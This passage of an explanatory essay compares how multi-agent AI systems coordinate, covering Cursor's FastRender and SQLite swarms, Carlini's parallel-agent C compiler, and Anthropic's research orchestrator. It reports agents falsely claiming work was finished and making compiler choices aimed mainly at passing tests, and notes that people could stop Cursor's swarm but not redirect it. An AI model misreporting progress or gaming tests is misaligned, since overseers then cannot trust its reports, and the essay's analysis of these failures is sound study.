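The researchers tried 15 settings, including both extremes, on five sets of questions. The agents had first practised on other questions and kept what they learned. For one set, MMLU-Pro, the researchers compared agents that had practised on similar questions with agents that had practised on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems.

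| Questions | Fully centralised | Fully decentralised | Best intermediate setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning) | 21.7% | 95.3% | 88.7% (at 0.9999) |
| AIME (competition maths) | 61.9% | 48.1% | 66.7% (at 0.6) |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects), practised on BBH | 66.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% (at 0.5) |
| MMLU-Pro, practised on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% (at 0.25 and 0.5001) |
| RBench-T (graduate-level questions) | 55.8% | 55.4% | 73.0% (at 0.5001) |
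| SMFR (problems with two investors) | 24.3% | 4.2% | 41.1% (at 0.0001) |

An intermediate setting came first in five of the six cases, but this would be likely even if all 15 settings were equally good. Because 13 of them are intermediate, one of those would come first by luck in 87% of cases, or about five out of six. The size of the leads is better evidence. Luck could explain a lead of 1.5 points on MMLU-Pro, but is unlikely to explain one of 17 points on RBench-T.

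Even the large gaps may have little to do with mixing the two systems. At a setting of 0.0001, nearly every piece still goes to the centralised system, so the main difference from a setting of 0 is that the coordinator divides the question first. Yet accuracy rose from 21.7% to 75.0% on BBH and from 24.3% to 41.1% on SMFR, where this was the best setting. Peng and colleagues say their results do not show that mixing causes the gains, and that dividing the task may contribute.

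Comparing only settings with pieces of the same size tests this. Mixing then beat the better of the two almost pure settings by more than about one percentage point in only one case, SMFR with large pieces. Small pieces handled almost entirely by the centralised system did better even than that mix. The experiment is therefore better evidence for dividing questions than for balancing command and independence. It is also weak evidence against having a centre, since every intermediate setting relied on one coordinator to divide the question and assemble the answer.

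Smaller pieces generally made accuracy more consistent between runs, probably because they left the agents fewer choices. Some other results varied widely between runs. When agents had practised on MMLU-Pro, the fully decentralised system scored about 46% in one run and 82% in the other, so its average of 64.3% is far from both scores.

All five agents used the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B. At the start, they differed only in numerical ratings of their supposed strengths. For example, the mathematical agent was rated 1.0 for maths and the others 0.6, but it was initially no better at maths. If the agents were real specialists with their own training, tools or information, it might matter much more which agent gets which piece of work. The team had five agents throughout, so the experiment cannot show how easily either system takes in a sixth.

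The questions also resembled exam questions more than work tasks. Kim and colleagues argue that agent teams that improve steadily on such questions can behave differently when they have to act, observe the result and adjust, because mistakes then accumulate from step to step. The setting that works best for exam questions may therefore not work well for running a bakery.

### Agreement among agents

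"Decentralised" also means different things in the two studies. In Peng's system, agents pass work along without having to agree on anything, while in Kim's they debate until they settle on an answer. Kim's team found that agents contradicted each other less in successful runs than in failed ones (the median share of contradictory text was 2.3% and 8.1% respectively). But runs in which the agents' outputs were very similar did slightly worse (similarity had a correlation of −0.136 with success), perhaps because agents that say the same thing contribute little to each other.

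Neither study reports how often agents fail to agree as their number grows. Three debaters are an easy test, because unanimity is much harder to reach in a larger group if members judge independently. But agents can persuade each other, and copies of one model may agree too readily, so it is hard to predict how often a debate among 50 agents would end in agreement.

### Robots that elect a leader

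Designers of robot teams have another reason to avoid a single planner, because each robot sees a different part of the building. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *DynaHMRC* that central planners based on language models get worse as robots join the team, because the planner has to read what every robot has seen and done, and models tend to miss important details in long inputs. The AI chief executive in Patel's automated firm would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

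In this design, each robot runs its own language model. The robots start by describing their abilities. One might have an arm but be unable to move around, while another can fly but cannot open a refrigerator. Each robot then proposes a division of the work and makes a short speech about why it should lead. The robots vote, and if they tie, they see the count and vote again. If several rounds produce no winner, a separate model chooses the leader.

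The winner's proposal guides the team, but each robot chooses its own actions based on what it sees, its recent history and the messages it receives. At regular intervals, all the robots report their progress and the leader revises the plan. This system is better described as a hybrid than as decentralised, the term Yu's team uses, because one robot divides the work and the others make local decisions.

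The researchers report that their robots succeeded more often than strong alternatives and needed fewer actions and messages. They call the results for larger teams promising within the sizes they tested. Their method avoids sending everything to one model, but setting up the team requires much more reading as it grows. With four robots, each reads the descriptions of three others, for 12 readings in all. With 12 robots there would be 132, and they would then have to read each other's proposals and speeches too. Once work begins, an extra robot adds much less reading, since it contributes one report to each discussion.

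The leader still has to read every report, so it could eventually become overloaded like a central planner, although only during the discussions. It also keeps its position for the whole task, and the discussions do not trigger a new election. If it broke down, the other robots could carry on with their current jobs, but the team might have nobody responsible for updating the plan.

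## Running hundreds of AI agents on one project

Kim's team tested at most nine agents together. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has run hundreds at once to build a web browser called FastRender. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin describes the designs he tried at Cursor and why he abandoned most of them. He first asked a single agent to plan the browser, then repeatedly told it to continue. It wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the whole project, and it often reported that it had finished when it was far from done.

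### Twenty equals and one file

Lin's first team had no leader. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not write to it at once. But agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without locking it first. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting.

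A lock limits a team in the same way as sequential work does in Amdahl's formula. Suppose each agent works on a task for ten minutes without the lock and holds the lock for another five. Alone, an agent finishes a task every 15 minutes. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so a team of any size can finish at most one task every five minutes. That is three times a single agent's rate, so agents beyond the third add nothing.

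Lin then replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting. But Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, his first account of the project, that the agents still made small, safe changes, avoided the hard tasks, and could work for long periods without making progress.

Lin blamed the equal agents' timidity on the lack of hierarchy, which is plausible because no agent was responsible for the whole browser. But his later article, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, suggests another cause. Agents working under planners also avoided changing core code, and Lin thinks they had learned this caution from working on programs that people maintain. Some of the equal agents' timidity may therefore have come from their training, in which case adding a hierarchy would not fix it.

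### One leader, then many

Next, Lin gave the agents different roles. A planner set out the work, an executor was responsible for completing it and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether another was necessary. This solved many of the coordination problems, but a new round could not start until the slowest worker had finished. If 19 workers take ten minutes and one takes an hour, the workers spend 79% of their combined time waiting. Adding workers makes it more likely that at least one will be very slow. The plan also stayed fixed during each round, so agents heading in the wrong direction could not correct themselves until the next round.

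Lin then removed the planner and the judge, and let the executor plan as it went along, without waiting for every worker. The executor also had to explore the code, assign tasks, review and merge the results, and decide when the job was done. It began to sleep at random, do the workers' jobs itself and claim too early that it had finished. Lin concluded that he had given it too many roles.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole browser and writes no code. It can hand part of the job, such as the styling of pages, to a sub-planner, which can create sub-planners of its own. Each worker takes a task and works on its own copy of the code without talking to other workers. When it finishes, it sends the planner that requested the work one report on what it did, any concerns and anything unexpected it found.

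The system grows by adding planners where existing ones have too much to do, as a company adds managers. A screenshot in the programmer Simon Willison's interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) shows nine planners with 111 tasks under way, about 12 each. Planners get no information about which worker will take a task, or whether any worker has taken it, so new workers can start without the planners being told.

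People had much less control over the system than the planners did. Lin told Willison that people could stop it after it had started but could not redirect it.

### Merging without a gatekeeper

Planners assigned all the work, but no agent was in charge of combining the results. Lin had originally added an integrator, which checked the workers' changes and merged them into the shared code, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) an hour, an integrator would have 3.6 seconds for each. Lin removed it and let workers merge their own changes. They sometimes changed the same file or reorganised the same code, and he accepted these clashes so that the work could go faster.

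He also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, one typing mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it and get in each other's way. Without the rule, agents could keep working and trust another agent to fix the mistake soon. Lin reports that the error rate stayed small and constant.

Even a constant error rate can leave a program broken most of the time. Suppose 1% of commits stop the program from compiling (being translated into a form that a computer can run), and each fault takes ten minutes to fix. At 1,000 commits an hour, that makes ten faults. If all the agents stop for each repair, every hour of work is followed by 100 minutes of waiting. If they continue and the faults occur at random times, none of them wait, but the program compiles only about 19% of the time. With faults in 3% of commits, it compiles less than 1% of the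 time. Lin therefore recommends keeping a separate clean version, which an agent makes by regularly taking a snapshot of the code and repairing it before release.

The system that grew to hundreds of agents was thus a hybrid, in which agents were assigned tasks but merged their work without central direction. Lin reports a peak of about 1,000 commits an hour and 10 million tool calls (actions such as running a command) in a week. In the interview, he put the peak at about 2,000 agents, spread over several machines, and "thousands" of commits an hour. Willison counted nearly 30,000 commits in the whole project, so even if agents made all of them during that week, the average would have been below 180 an hour.

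### How good the browser was

Commits measure activity, so outsiders had to look at the browser itself. Two days after Cursor announced it in January 2026, the pseudonymous programmer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that it would not compile. An attempt to build it produced 34 errors, and none of the last 100 commits compiled cleanly. The system could make 100 commits in six minutes at its peak rate, so their failure is weak evidence that the browser had never worked. But it suggests that Cursor had published the code without the clean version that Lin's design requires.

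Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser, and Willison (2026) got it running on his own computer, as he describes in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's homepage looked mostly right, apart from some unstyled buttons and a huge plus sign, and his own website was readable.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the browser's code 1.3 out of 5 stars for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. The architecture scored 2.1 because its components were too closely connected. The firm estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The firm sells the tool it used, so it benefits from finding problems, but it rated the browser on the same scale as tens of thousands of other systems. Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment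 and did not expect people to use it.

Annoyed by the publicity, embedding-shapes then directed a single agent to build a simpler browser. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that this took three days and 20,000 lines of code, and that the browser displayed his site correctly except for a missing image. FastRender had between one and three million lines, depending on the source, but it was also far more ambitious and included an unfinished engine for running JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. Because the projects differed in ambition and a skilled person steered the single agent, they are a poor test of one agent against many. They do show that a basic browser does not need thousands of agents or a million lines of code.

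It is harder to say how much Lin's design changes helped, because Cursor was reporting on its own work and did not compare the designs under controlled conditions. Lin also switched from Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, and he kept improving the instructions. In his first account, he said the instructions mattered more than the models or the software that coordinated them. A later run was several times faster after agents split the browser's code into smaller packages, which reduced the time they spent waiting for it to compile. Lin's explanation of why the shared file failed is more convincing than his overall ranking of designs, because a lock that only one agent can hold at a time would slow any large team.

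### The same design on a database

Later in 2026, Lin tested an old and a new version of Cursor's system on the same task, with the same models and time limit. Each had to recreate SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet, the original program or the tests that Cursor used to grade them.

With the model Grok 4.5, the old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times as many as the new one. It also had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, where changes by different agents clash, and the conflict rate was still rising when Cursor paused it. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, produced 7,771 of those conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the tests.

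The results qualify the case for letting agents merge their work without central control. This had worked acceptably on the browser, where Lin told Willison that most commits did not conflict. A browser may be easier to divide into separate parts than a database, and Cursor had also split the browser into several streams of work. But Grok 4.5 may have been a poor fit for the old system, since that system's scores after four hours ranged from 11% to 77% depending on the model. The new system scored between 73% and 85%, and later passed all the tests with every combination of models.

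In the new system, a neutral agent settles each conflict for the agents involved. This restores some central judgement without bringing back the integrator's queue, because work that does not conflict goes straight through. The arrangement resembles Garicano's company, where people pass on only the problems they cannot solve themselves. Planners also record their design decisions in shared documents, and other agents review the work from different angles. If a file becomes too large, the system blocks new changes until an outside agent has split it up.

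Lin made all these changes at once and also changed the software that stores the code, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered most. It is still good evidence that the changes helped as a whole, because the task and models stayed the same. With Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code for the database engine and the new one used 9,908.

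The costs ranged from $1,339, with Opus 4.8 planning and Composer 2.5 doing the work, to $10,565, with GPT-5.5 in both roles. Lin concludes that an expensive model can make the difficult decisions and leave the rest to cheaper ones. Kim's team found that a weak orchestrator with strong agents did slightly better than the reverse. The two findings may be compatible, because Composer 2.5 is cheaper but not necessarily weaker. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that it performs about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks. Lin also did not test expensive workers under a cheap planner.

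### Sixteen agents without a leader

A large project can also make progress without an orchestrator. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000.

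Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave each agent its own workspace and let it choose its own tasks. To claim a task, an agent added a file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that stored the code forced the second to choose another. Agents merged their own changes. Conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

Cursor's equal agents had also used locks, but they all had to update the same file. Carlini's agents locked one task at a time, so an agent working on one part of the compiler did not hold up agents working on other parts. He also used a newer model, which may have handled the locks better.

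Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. When hundreds of tests were failing for different reasons, each agent could fix a different one, so there was less need for a planner to divide the work. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, an operating system whose core is one huge program. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes.

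Carlini solved this by using GCC, an established compiler, to compile most of Linux's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. Each agent then worked on different files and found different bugs. Dividing the task this way made the extra agents useful again, and Carlini didn't have to put anyone in charge of them.

The compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor, although it relied on GCC for one small part on one of them. It also passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. But the programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off, and new features often broke old ones. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and called it a competent textbook implementation with nothing novel in it. He thought some design choices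 served mainly to pass the tests, and that the compiler would not generalise well beyond them. Tests can coordinate a team without a leader, but agents may neglect whatever the tests don't cover.

Carlini's team of agents had no orchestrator, but it still needed some agents to do work that no individual task covered. Because agents often rewrote functions that already existed, Carlini told one to find and combine duplicates. He told others to improve the compiler's speed, design and documentation.

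### Research with a lead agent

Searching for information is usually easier to divide among agents than programming. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator that plans the work and sends several agents to search for different things at once. A team with Opus 4 directing agents that used the smaller Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better on Anthropic's internal test than Opus 4 alone. For example, the team found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

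The team probably also benefited from doing more work. Anthropic says that teams typically use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with four times for a single agent. On a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. These figures don't show how well a single agent would have done with nearly four times as many tokens, though it would have had to handle far more information at once.

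Early versions sometimes created 50 agents for a simple question. Vague instructions also led to wasted work. When the orchestrator asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one agent investigated the car industry's problems in 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. Anthropic found that each agent needed a goal, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. The orchestrator still had to wait for every agent in a group to finish before continuing, so one slow search could hold up the rest, as in Lin's second design.

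### When one more agent helps

An extra agent helps only if it does more work than it creates for the others. Suppose any two agents working on the same part of a program have a 1% chance of conflicting each hour, and each conflict takes 30 minutes of an agent's time to resolve. An agent that joins *n* others then creates an average of 0.3 × *n* minutes of extra work every hour. The table compares a program that all the agents work on together with one that planners have divided so that the new agent shares its part with only 20 others.

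| Agents already working | Extra work per hour, undivided program | Extra work per hour, divided program |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 200 | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 400 | 120 minutes | 6 minutes |

In the undivided program, a new agent stops being useful once there are 200 agents, because resolving its conflicts takes as much time as it contributes. In the divided program, a new agent contributes 54 useful minutes an hour however many agents there are. Simon's nearly decomposable systems have the same advantage. A neutral agent that resolves each conflict in three minutes would raise the undivided program's limit from 200 agents to 2,000, so dividing the work and settling conflicts quickly can partly substitute for each other.

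Some tasks are already divided into parts before the agents start. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the work to rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in another programming language. They wrote more than a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. The old program probably made the work much easier to divide, because its files showed which pieces the new one needed.

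Each agent also needs a workspace where it can make changes without disturbing the others. Giving each agent its own copy of the code is not always enough, because agents on the same machine can still slow each other down. Cursor ran about 300 agents on each machine, and when hundreds of them compiled the browser at once, the disk could not keep up.

A new worker communicates with its planner through a standard report, which the planner needs time to read. If 300 workers each finish a task every two hours, a single planner would receive 150 reports an hour, while a planner with 12 workers would receive six. Reports need to include problems as well as results, because a planner that receives only news of finished tasks cannot tell when its plan is wrong.

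Finally, every goal needs an owner. Without one, an extra agent can choose another easy task and leave the difficult one undone, as Cursor's equal agents did. Two owners who don't know about each other can also duplicate work. This happened among planners in the old system's attempt at SQLite, and the program ended up with three separate SQL packages.

The owner must also tell the workers enough about the goal. One of the browser's agents needed a JavaScript engine before other agents had finished writing theirs, so it added an existing one called QuickJS and planned to replace it later. This was sensible for its own task, but Lin had wanted the agents to build the browser from scratch. He had not told them which outside code they could use, and adding more workers with the same instructions would not have helped. In a later run, he listed the libraries they must not use, which fixed the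 problem.
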